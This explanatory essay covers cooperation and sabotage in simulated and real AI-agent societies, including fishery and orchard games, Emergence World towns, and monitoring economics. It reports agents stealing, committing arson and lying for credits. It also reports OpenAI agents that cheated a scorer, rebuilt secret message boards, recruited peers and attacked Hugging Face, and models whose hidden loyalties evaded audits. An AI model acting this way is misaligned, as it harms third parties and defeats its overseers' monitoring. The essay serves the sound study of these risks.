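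Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and when those run out it starves and leaves the game. The three versions of the lake differ in how many agents they can feed. The harshest shrinks until it can hold only 56 units. Four agents can then take 28 a round indefinitely, because the 28 left over double back to 56. Five agents need 35, which leaves 21, and these double to 42. The next round leaves 7, which double to 14, enough to feed two agents.

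The table shows how often a group reached the last round without anyone starving. Each figure comes from 40 runs. Expelled agents don't count as starving, so a group can succeed by expelling a member.

| Lake | No laws | Agents write laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for all five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for all five | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government appears to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

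The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group but voted them down. About 17% of proposals would have expelled an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. In the harshest setting, most of these expulsion proposals would have removed at least two members at once, often including the proposal's author.

Rehm tried three changes to the harshest setting. Letting one agent pass laws on its own raised the share of groups that survived without starvation to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. Letting the models reason longer raised it to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups survived by expelling members. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, but ten of those 11 groups kept all five members by sharing out the money.

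### The power of the ballot paper

In a separate test, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would expel an agent. When the expulsion was immediate, the preview named the victim and 8% of voters approved. When it was delayed to a later round, the preview showed no victim and 55% approved. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most understood what they were voting for. Showing voters the full program instead of the summary lowered approval to 4% for the immediate version and 35% for the delayed one.

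Small changes to the prompt had even larger effects. In the harshest setting, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time when the prompt included a sentence about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it included one about self-interest. Telling agents that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced their approval for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 points for telling them that the expelled agent would not survive.

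These votes concerned only two laws, so the percentages may not hold for others. But the results suggest a weakness in any society that lets AI agents vote. An agent with a hidden sponsor might be able to get a rival expelled without many allies, just by controlling how proposals appear on the ballot.

### Adding steadfast cooperators

Samaritan agents, which cooperate with everyone, can raise cooperation among people who loosely copy one another. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether Samaritan agents have a similar effect on language models. Five copies of one model play ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Players see statistics from earlier matches but cannot tell which players they have met before.

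The players know from the prompt how many rounds there will be, which makes cooperation harder. In the tenth and last round, a selfish player defects because there are no later rounds for that choice to affect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People often cooperate for most of such a game anyway and defect near the end.

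Jung and colleagues told none, two or all five of the players in a group to be steadfast, which meant cooperating by default, forgiving occasional defections and not exploiting the final rounds. The table shows how much more or less the other three players cooperated when two were steadfast, compared with players in a group that had none.

| Model | Type | Change in the others' cooperation (percentage points) |
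|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −11.5 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperated more or about the same, while the two instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly, cooperated less. Llama's result fits its behaviour in another test, where it cooperated less with generous partners than with partners that exploited it, so adding generous partners would be expected to make it less cooperative.

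The steadfast players didn't always cooperate. Their instructions let them punish a defection briefly, and they cooperated less in mixed groups than when all five players had the same instructions. The drop ranged from about 4 percentage points for Qwen to 24 for Gemma. They were therefore not a committed minority in the strict sense, because their behaviour depended on the other players. The experiment also tested only three mixes, so it can't show how many steadfast agents a group needs, and it used only small models.

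The reasoning models erred differently, sometimes treating each round as if it were the only one. Qwen's written reasoning sometimes stopped at the fact that defecting earns more in a single round and left out how the partner would react. Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Against programmed opponents, Qwen had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones. With the reminder, the difference grew to 80 points.

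### Five towns of ten agents

The games so far give agents only a few things to do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each town had more than 40 places to visit, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and the agents had more than 120 tools for talking, writing, trading and voting. All five towns had the same rules and ten roles. In four of them, every agent in the town ran on the same model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

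Agents constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal them. If 70% of the agents agree, they can change the town's constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one. Punching, theft and arson are against the rules, but the agents have a tool for doing each.

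The table combines survivor counts from Akkil and colleagues with crime totals from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an account by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The total for the mixed town is uncertain, because the breakdown by agent in the paper adds up to only 237.

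A town's crime level didn't predict whether its agents survived. Everyone in the Gemini town survived, although it had the most crime and the total was still rising at the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to stay alive, and all of them died within a week. Grok's town lasted about four days. In its first recorded fight, one agent punched another and was hit back within the same minute, and assaults, threats and thefts soon became common.

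The Claude town had no crimes or deaths and added 32 articles to its constitution, but 98% of its votes were in favour, which suggests that the agents approved almost anything. Akkil and colleagues also checked suspicious statements against the town's records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. That was the highest number in any town. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Grok agents told four such lies in about four days, which is nearly the same daily rate, and because a single lie told to five agents counted as five cases.

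### Did bad company corrupt the Claude agents?

In the mixed town, Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from those around it. If so, testing an agent alone would do little to predict how it will behave in a society whose members have other loyalties.

This claim rests on a small incident. One of the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed no offences, and the other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent, Flora, had twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than adoption of local habits. A tit-for-tat player would also commit no offences among cooperators and retaliate against a defector.

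Grok agents changed more, and in the other direction, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think that the better-behaved majority restrained them. Another possible explanation is that Grok agents in the mixed town had fewer neighbours likely to hit back, which would have limited fighting. Gemini agents improved only slightly, from 5.3% to 4.2%.

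Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the offences in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town. The third, Anchor, committed three. Anchor's role was to stir up conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary, so neither the model nor the role can fully explain the difference. Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. By then seven of the ten agents had died, according to Emergence AI, so there were fewer left to commit crimes, though growing restraint could also have played a part.

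### How much weight the towns can bear

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern was consistent, but their published figures come from one run of each. They present the results as illustrations and don't claim to rank the models. A ranking would be unreliable anyway, because they chose cheaper models over each company's best and ran Grok with its reasoning mode off. Emergence AI is also demonstrating its own product in the study. Fortune (2026) describes the company as a startup that sells AI to businesses. Other teams would need to rerun the towns to settle whether the results hold.

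A more basic problem is that the designers gave agents ways to commit crimes and suggested reasons to use them. The prompt tells agents that they can restore their influence by asserting dominance, and it lists punching and intimidation among the ways to do so before adding that violence is criminal. The description of arson says to use it only if the "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", and one role tells its agent to take what it can. Akkil and colleagues included these tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas. But a model could reasonably interpret all this as a cue to role-play, and the crime figures may partly measure how readily each model does so. They don't show how often the same models would steal if they were managing real bank accounts.

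### Do these societies tell us about people, or about AI?

There are good reasons to doubt that language-model societies can stand in for human ones, though researchers sometimes use them that way. Piatti and colleagues, for example, hope that GovSim can help test theories of human psychology. Faulkner and colleagues cite studies in which models that simulated voters misrepresented the population and missed what sways individuals. People typically cooperate for a while and then switch to defection, but in games run by Jung and colleagues, the models often defected at scattered points or switched back and forth.

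One good reply to the objection that language models are poor copies of humans is that the simulations are still useful as tests of the agents themselves. Companies already deploy agents built on models like these, so a town of Claude agents can be direct evidence about Claude agents. This reply works only if the agents behave in the simulation as they would in real use, and the experiments above give reason for caution. One sentence moved Rehm's agents from almost always refusing their own removal to almost always accepting it. A finding that Claude agents are peaceful therefore applies to one version of Claude with a particular prompt and set of tools. Comparisons within one setup, such as the same lake with and without laws, are more trustworthy because the wording is largely the same in both conditions.

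These societies leave out most of what makes a hybrid population difficult. None has human members. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim so that people could take part, but left that to future work. The agents also tend to be closely related. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that all five agents in a run of the original GovSim are instances of the same model. The mixed town is an exception, with agents from four developers, but those agents didn't necessarily have different loyalties. Every agent there had the same instruction, to do what it believed was best for itself, the community, the city and the universe.

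Most importantly, the agents have no principals. A GovSim fisher keeps its own catch and can agree to take less. Suppose instead that each fisher works for a different company, and one company has told its agent to bring home 15 tons a month. The other four can talk to that agent, but it may not be free to agree to less. If they keep taking 10 tons each, the total catch is 55 tons a month, and a lake that starts full is empty in the fourth month. They can save the lake by cutting their own catch to 8.75 tons each, but then they catch less because of an order that none of them can change.

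## How many malicious agents can a society withstand?

The number of malicious agents a society can withstand depends on what the society needs to keep going. A group of 100 agents that must reach the same decision can tolerate up to 33 traitors if its messages carry no signatures. In experiments, the share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to two-thirds of the group. A single member can cause a shared fishery to collapse. These figures assume that nobody changes sides. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, agents recruited one another, so the initial number of malicious agents was a poor guide to the final number.

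### Reaching the same decision

Computer scientists study this problem through a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders the others to attack or retreat, and they tell each other what they heard. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who send different messages to different people. All the loyal generals must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

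Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signed messages, *n* participants can guarantee agreement among the loyal ones despite *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. A group of 100 agents can therefore tolerate at most 33 traitors.

The case of three generals shows why. Suppose the commander tells Anna to attack, but Ben tells her that his order was to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Anna can't tell which. She has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Ben is in the same position with the opposite order. He therefore retreats, and the two loyal generals do different things.

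A fourth general, Carla, solves the problem. Anna, Ben and Carla compare their orders and follow the majority. If Ben lies, Anna still has two reports of "attack" against one of "retreat". If the commander is the traitor, all three have the same honest reports and make the same choice.

Unforgeable signatures also solve the problem, because Ben can no longer misreport his order. Loyal agents can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive on time. But a signature only proves who sent a message and doesn't show whom the sender serves. Signatures also don't help decide who counts as a member. In an open network of 100 honest agents without signed messages, a sponsor who registers 50 fake accounts exceeds the limit, since 150 members can tolerate only 49 traitors.

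In the theorem, traitors can do harm only by sending messages, so it doesn't apply to damage to a shared resource. Five fishers can agree to catch 10 tons each, but a traitor among them can still take 30. The theorem also doesn't cover persuasion, because its loyal generals may believe a lie about the orders but never join the traitors.

### Overturning a convention

A convention, such as driving on the right, lasts because people expect each other to follow it. A committed minority, which keeps to one behaviour whatever others do, can overturn a convention even if it makes up well under half the population.

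Suppose the members of a large population meet at random, and each does whatever most of its last five partners did. Then 20% of them commit to a new convention. By chance, about 6% of the others will have met at least three committed members in their last five meetings, so they switch. This raises the share of members who follow the new convention to about 25%, which makes more of the others switch, until everyone has switched. If only 10% are committed, adoption stalls at about 11%. The tipping point in this example is between 16% and 17%.

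*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) looked for such tipping points among language models. Most populations had 24 copies of one model. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked one of two letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents had a record of their last few rounds but were not told that they belonged to a group.

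The populations soon settled on a shared letter. Most models favoured one of the two, even when a single agent with no history showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that already agreed on a letter and added agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
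|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the letter they didn't favour without outside pressure. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% and an experiment with people that found a tipping point of 25%.

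The experiment gives no universal threshold, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The Llama-3 tests also used a larger population and a shorter memory, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The more lasting result is probably the difference between the two letters. A sponsor promoting something the agents already lean towards may need very few agents of its own, and testing one agent at a time may not reveal that leaning.

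Agents on a public platform can often see what everyone else is doing, not just one partner. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested this with groups of up to 1,000. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, agents saw a list of everybody else's opinions and chose again. They got no reward for agreeing, but most models tended to follow the majority. The probability that an agent chose opinion A was close to

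½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The "majority force" *β* measures how strongly agents conform. If 60% of the group hold A, an agent chooses A 55% of the time when *β* is 0.5 and 83% of the time when *β* is 4.

For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew, until agreement became practically impossible. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest size tested.

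None of these agents was malicious, but the formula can give an estimate of a tipping point. Suppose a share *c* of a large population always chooses B and the rest follow the formula. A majority for A can last only if *m* = (1 − *c*)tanh(*βm*) − *c* has a solution above zero. Such a solution exists until *c* reaches about 16% when *β* is 2 and about 29% when *β* is 4, so conformity protects a convention from a committed minority.

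Conformity protects bad conventions just as well as good ones. In Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), a news report on the study, De Marzo warns that individually aligned agents can settle into collectively misaligned states through conformity alone. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because the agents chose between two opinions, neither of them right or wrong, and agents that copy a meaningless choice might still refuse to copy a harmful one.

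### One bad member in a commons

A commons can be much more fragile than a convention. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four agents uncooperative in GovSim's shared-resource games. Before each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that agent a plan for what to take and say each month, then revised it as the others reacted. The plans followed six kinds of behavior, which the table ranks by their effect on a fishery run by GPT-4.1-mini agents.

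| Conduct | What the agent does | Speed of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Greed | Takes far more than its share | Fastest |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early, leaving the others to accept worse terms | Fastest |
| Threat | Demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects | Medium |
| Panic buying | Overfishes early for fear that others will | Medium |
| Deception | Promises restraint while planning to overfish | Slower |
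| Punishment | Fishes moderately until someone breaks the limit, then overfishes in return | Slowest |

Deception was slower than open greed, but slow damage isn't necessarily milder in a real society, where it might also take longer to notice.

The next table gives averages over all six kinds of conduct. Runs again lasted at most 12 months, and overuse is the share of harvests that exceeded the sustainable amount.

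| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

The claim by Kulshreshtha and colleagues that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable is true only of the two GPT models. Mistral-7B agents ruined the resource in the first month even without a saboteur.

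The overuse figures suggest that the uncooperative agent wasn't the only one taking too much. One agent in four makes at most a quarter of the harvests, yet overuse among GPT-4.1-mini agents rose from zero to 34%. The others may have started copying the uncooperative agent, or they may have kept to their usual catch while the stock shrank, until that amount was no longer safe.

One agent can be enough to make the lake collapse. In one of the plans, the greedy agent takes 25 tons of fish a month. As with the fisher under orders to bring home 15 tons, the others can save the lake only by catching less. Here they must limit themselves to about 8.3 tons each, which rewards the greedy agent. If it takes more than 50 tons a month, the lake collapses even if the others stop fishing.

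The number of malicious agents therefore matters less than how much each of them can take. If nobody could take more than 12.5 tons a month, a full lake would survive even if all four agents were greedy. Kulshreshtha and colleagues didn't test such defences. But Rehm's law-writing agents passed catch limits far more often than expulsions, so limits may also be easier to adopt.

### People and language models with a saboteur

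People seem to cope better with a saboteur than older language models did. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard. Six trees hold up to 64 apples. Picked apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree, but a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. In every game, a programmed bot harvested without restraint.

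The experimenters also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. On trees with more than one apple, each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing each time, which gave nine scenarios of differing difficulty. Some groups played in silence. In the others, people could send ten-second voice messages and the GPT-4 agents could write up to 50 words at a time.

The resilience score combines four measures: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally players share the harvest, and how long they wait between apples. Each measure has a baseline, its level without disruption, which is the same for people and language models. The score for a measure is roughly its average over time as a share of that baseline. Suppose a game lasts 250 steps and the first shock comes at step 50. If the number of apples then averages 60% of the baseline for 50 steps and 80% for the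 last 150, the score for apples is (50 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 150)/250 = 0.8.

A harmonic mean then combines the four scores, giving extra weight to the lowest, so a group can't make up for killing its trees by sharing the last apples fairly. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 give about 0.57, while an ordinary average would give 0.81.

Human groups scored high even as the shocks became more severe, and communication helped them only a little. GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate did much worse as the shocks increased. Communication improved their scores, but not to the human level. People also left more apples and trees intact, while the GPT-4 agents tended to use up everything.

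Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then gave human groups a version that lasted four times as long, with slower regrowth. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios, and about 60% of the trees survived. The harvest was slightly less equal when people could talk, possibly because they worked together to keep the bot away from the apples. If so, they were containing the bot as well as restraining themselves. The fishers in GovSim had no direct way to contain a saboteur.

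The comparison is unfair to current AI because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and played from written descriptions of a map that people could see on a screen. Some of its failures may therefore have come from poor spatial understanding. The experiment also didn't include groups that mixed people with language models, so it can't show whether a few people would make a group of AI agents more resilient, or whether the agents would make the people less resilient.

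### The attack on Hugging Face

The main real case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone. OpenAI enables communication between agents in only a minority of its training and testing. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents working at the same time and set up a shared message board.

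About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible exercises.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its agents had already found ways to message one another in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but let the evaluation continue. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off the messaging in early July and the agents built a new board.

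### How agents joined, and why one refused

Typically, an agent came across the board while looking for a way to cheat on its own exercise, and found others there offering help. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote. The board soon had joint projects with dozens or hundreds of participants. The attack grew out of one of these, though the agents hadn't arrived with a plan to attack anyone.

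One agent became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. It made some long-running agents recruiters, who found agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the group. These experiments could ruin an agent's chance of completing its own exercise. One recruiter told an agent, "please honor commit", after arguing that the agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

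The agents seem to have needed less persuasion to join the attack itself. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they reasoned that it would help everyone's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Many of these agents were good cooperators by the standards of a social dilemma, because they gave up their own chances to help the group, even though the group was attacking a third party.

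At least one agent refused. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, it reasoned that another agent was probably behind a suspicious Hugging Face account, might be trying to reach hidden records, and was acting maliciously. At most about 50 of the 533 agents did not quickly join, and some of them may have been busy with other work or have reached the end of their runs rather than refused. One documented refusal is too little evidence to explain what makes an agent resist.

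The 90% figure also isn't an estimate of how many AI agents would join an attack if asked. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. Many of those on the board had come because they were already trying to cheat, and nobody knows what the other agents OpenAI had launched would have done if they had found it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Because these agents often made mistakes, the counts are approximate. The motives of the agents being studied are inferred from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. OpenAI could also redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

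### Well-placed agents and open channels

A malicious agent's position in a network can matter more than the number of other malicious agents. In the letter game, a committed agent can influence only one partner at a time, but a message on a shared board can reach every reader. During its active periods, the coordinator on the agents' board sent about 10% of all assignments, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

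Attack activity fell sharply on July 12, after the runs of many agents had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. This fits the idea that the attack depended on a few agents. But hundreds of ordinary participants stopped at about the same time, and the attack had produced little that helped trick the scorer, so the coordinators' departure may not have been decisive.

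Communication can raise or lower the threshold. In the orchard, it helped GPT-4 agents keep their trees alive despite the saboteur, but on the message board it turned separate attempts at cheating into a joint attack. The agents' existing goals may explain the difference, since the orchard players all needed apples next month, while many agents on the board were trying to fool the same scorer. Banning communication would also prevent useful cooperation, and OpenAI's experience suggests a ban may be hard to enforce.

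### Copies that fail together

Counting malicious agents can mislead if many of the agents are copies of one another. AI instances that share weights or inherited instructions form a lineage, and so tend to succeed or fail together. The agents in the ExploitGym runs came from only a few models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. If one copy would join the attack, others in the same situation probably would too.

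Suppose a society of 100 agents can tolerate up to 33 malicious ones, and each agent has a 5% chance of turning malicious. If the agents turn independently, about five will do so, and the chance of more than 33 is negligible. If they are all copies that turn together, there is a 5% chance that all 100 become malicious.

| Lineages | Agents in each | Chance of more than 33 traitors |
|---|---|---|
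| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 9.75% |
| 4 | 25 | 1.4% |

Two lineages are worse than one here, because either could fail and one failure is enough to cross the threshold. With four lineages, at least two must fail. Diversity helps only if no single lineage is large enough to cross the threshold alone and the lineages fail independently. Models from different companies may not fail independently, because they may share training data and weaknesses.

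### When defection spreads

If malicious agents can recruit others, the number a society can withstand depends on how easily agents change sides. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes of the incident. Chassang likewise suggests that visible successes helped deviant agents win others over. The timing is consistent with this, since hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack soon after a second agent confirmed an early success. But the agents were similar models with similar problems, so some may have decided to join independently once they had the same information.

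Imitation can also spread good behaviour, as may have happened to the Grok agents in the mixed town of Emergence World. How far defection spreads depends on how many others each new defector recruits. Suppose a society starts with ten malicious agents and each recruits 0.5 others on average. The ten recruit five, who recruit two or three more, and the total levels off at about 20. If each recruits 0.9 on average, the total is about 100. If each recruits more than one, defection will probably spread until few agents are left who can be persuaded.

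Making agents harder to recruit can therefore be more effective than removing the original offenders. Lowering the recruitment rate from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the total from 100 to 20, whereas removing five of the original ten and leaving the rate at 0.9 cuts it to about 50.

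## Can monitoring show whom an agent serves?

Monitoring can often show what an agent has done, and a register can show who owns it, but neither shows whom it serves. An agent with a hidden sponsor may follow every rule until the sponsor tells it to break one, and until then its record looks like an honest agent's. Most monitoring schemes therefore track conduct and try to make cheating unprofitable for agents of any loyalty.

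### How much checking is enough

Game theorists call the basic problem the inspection game. An agent can keep the rules and gain nothing extra, or cheat and gain *g*. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *c*, and a cheat they catch loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. On average, cheating earns (1 − *c*)*g* − *cF*, which is less than zero when

*c* > *g*/(*g* + *F*)

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the fine is 90, inspectors must catch more than 10% of cheats to deter cheating. If their test catches only half of the cheats they inspect, they must inspect more than 20% of agents. They must also choose agents unpredictably, because an agent that knows it won't be inspected can cheat freely.

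The fine matters as much as the test. An agent that can drop its name and return under a new one never pays the fine, so *F* is zero and the inspectors would have to catch every cheat. High stakes also raise the share of cheats they must catch. If the gain from cheating is 810 and the fine is still 90, that share is more than 90%.

Inspectors also have incentives. Suppose an inspection costs 2, catching a cheating agent prevents 20 in damage, and the test catches half of the cheating agents it is used on. An inspection then saves more than it costs only if more than 20% of agents cheat. An inspector who considers only the immediate savings will stop once cheating falls below that level, and cheating will become profitable again. To keep cheating near zero, someone has to keep paying for inspections even when they rarely catch anyone.

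### When malicious agents are rare

When few agents are malicious, even a good test can flag more honest agents than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are malicious, and a test flags 90% of the malicious agents and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 malicious agents and 495 honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 495 |
| **Cleared** | 10 | 9,405 |

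The test flags 585 agents, of which 90, or 15%, are malicious. Running a second, equally good test on those 585 would flag 81 malicious agents and about 25 honest ones. But this works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An honest agent with an unusual job, such as probing a company's security, might look suspicious on both.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest agents are sometimes fined too, which reduces what they gain by being honest. In the inspection game above, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the share of agents that inspectors must cover from 20% to 22%, and a rate of 20% raises it to 31%.

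Assuming that a test catches 90% of malicious agents is optimistic when their malice shows only in rare situations. In May 2026, researchers reported training models with a narrow hidden loyalty that black-box audits missed. These audits use only a model's inputs and outputs. If a test never detects such agents but still flags 5% of innocent ones, every agent it flags is innocent.

### Sandboxes and registers

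A central authority could monitor the agents, or the rules of a market could automate much of the monitoring. People can't follow each trade as it happens, because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for guardrails to be in place before agents trade on a large scale.

They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and it is more or less permeable depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless the current course changes. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. In a permeable agent economy, a similar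 crash could spread to people's savings and jobs.

One way to make the boundary less permeable is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. This could also make monitoring easier. If agents make a million trades a day but only 200 large withdrawals, people can examine the withdrawals. However, no single company or government decides how permeable the boundary is across the whole economy. A firm that keeps its agents inside a sandbox may lose business to one that doesn't, so sandboxing also depends on firms cooperating with each other.

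*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, describes how a market could hold agents to account. Every agent, including any created by other agents, would have an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. A tamper-resistant log would record what agents did. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would also have to alter all the later ones. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

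In the inspection game, these measures make the fine collectable, because an agent that has deposited 90 can't escape the penalty by changing its name. The measures also make fake accounts less useful, since 50 agents with one registered owner would count as one party. A determined sponsor could still hide behind several companies.

The registered owner may not be the party that the agent serves. Suppose a supplier secretly pays the developer of a shop's purchasing assistant to favour its goods. The register correctly names the shop as the owner and the log correctly lists every order, but the supplier's arrangement appears in neither. The shop can use the log to check whether the assistant passed over cheaper offers, but it first needs a reason to suspect the assistant.

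### Letting the agents judge one another

Agents can also do some of the monitoring themselves, by remembering who cheated them and telling others. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Some agents initially preferred the common good and others their own gain.

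After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and updated a similar assessment of itself. It could pass its opinion on as gossip. It then decided whether to keep the partner as a contact, so agents with bad reputations could gradually lose contacts. No humans took part.

The agents played three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and in another they chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, who could honour or break an agreement about how to share the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated, took part or completed a successful investment in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

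| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Recorded reputations accounted for most of the difference, while gossip added only two to four percentage points. Gossip may have added little because most of it was praise, which does little to warn others about a traitor. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive, whereas people gossip more readily about bad behaviour.

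*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises this design for placing altruistic agents in the group from the start, and studies gossip among purely self-interested agents instead. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), that study found that written gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before deciding what to do. Cooperation therefore doesn't seem to require altruists.

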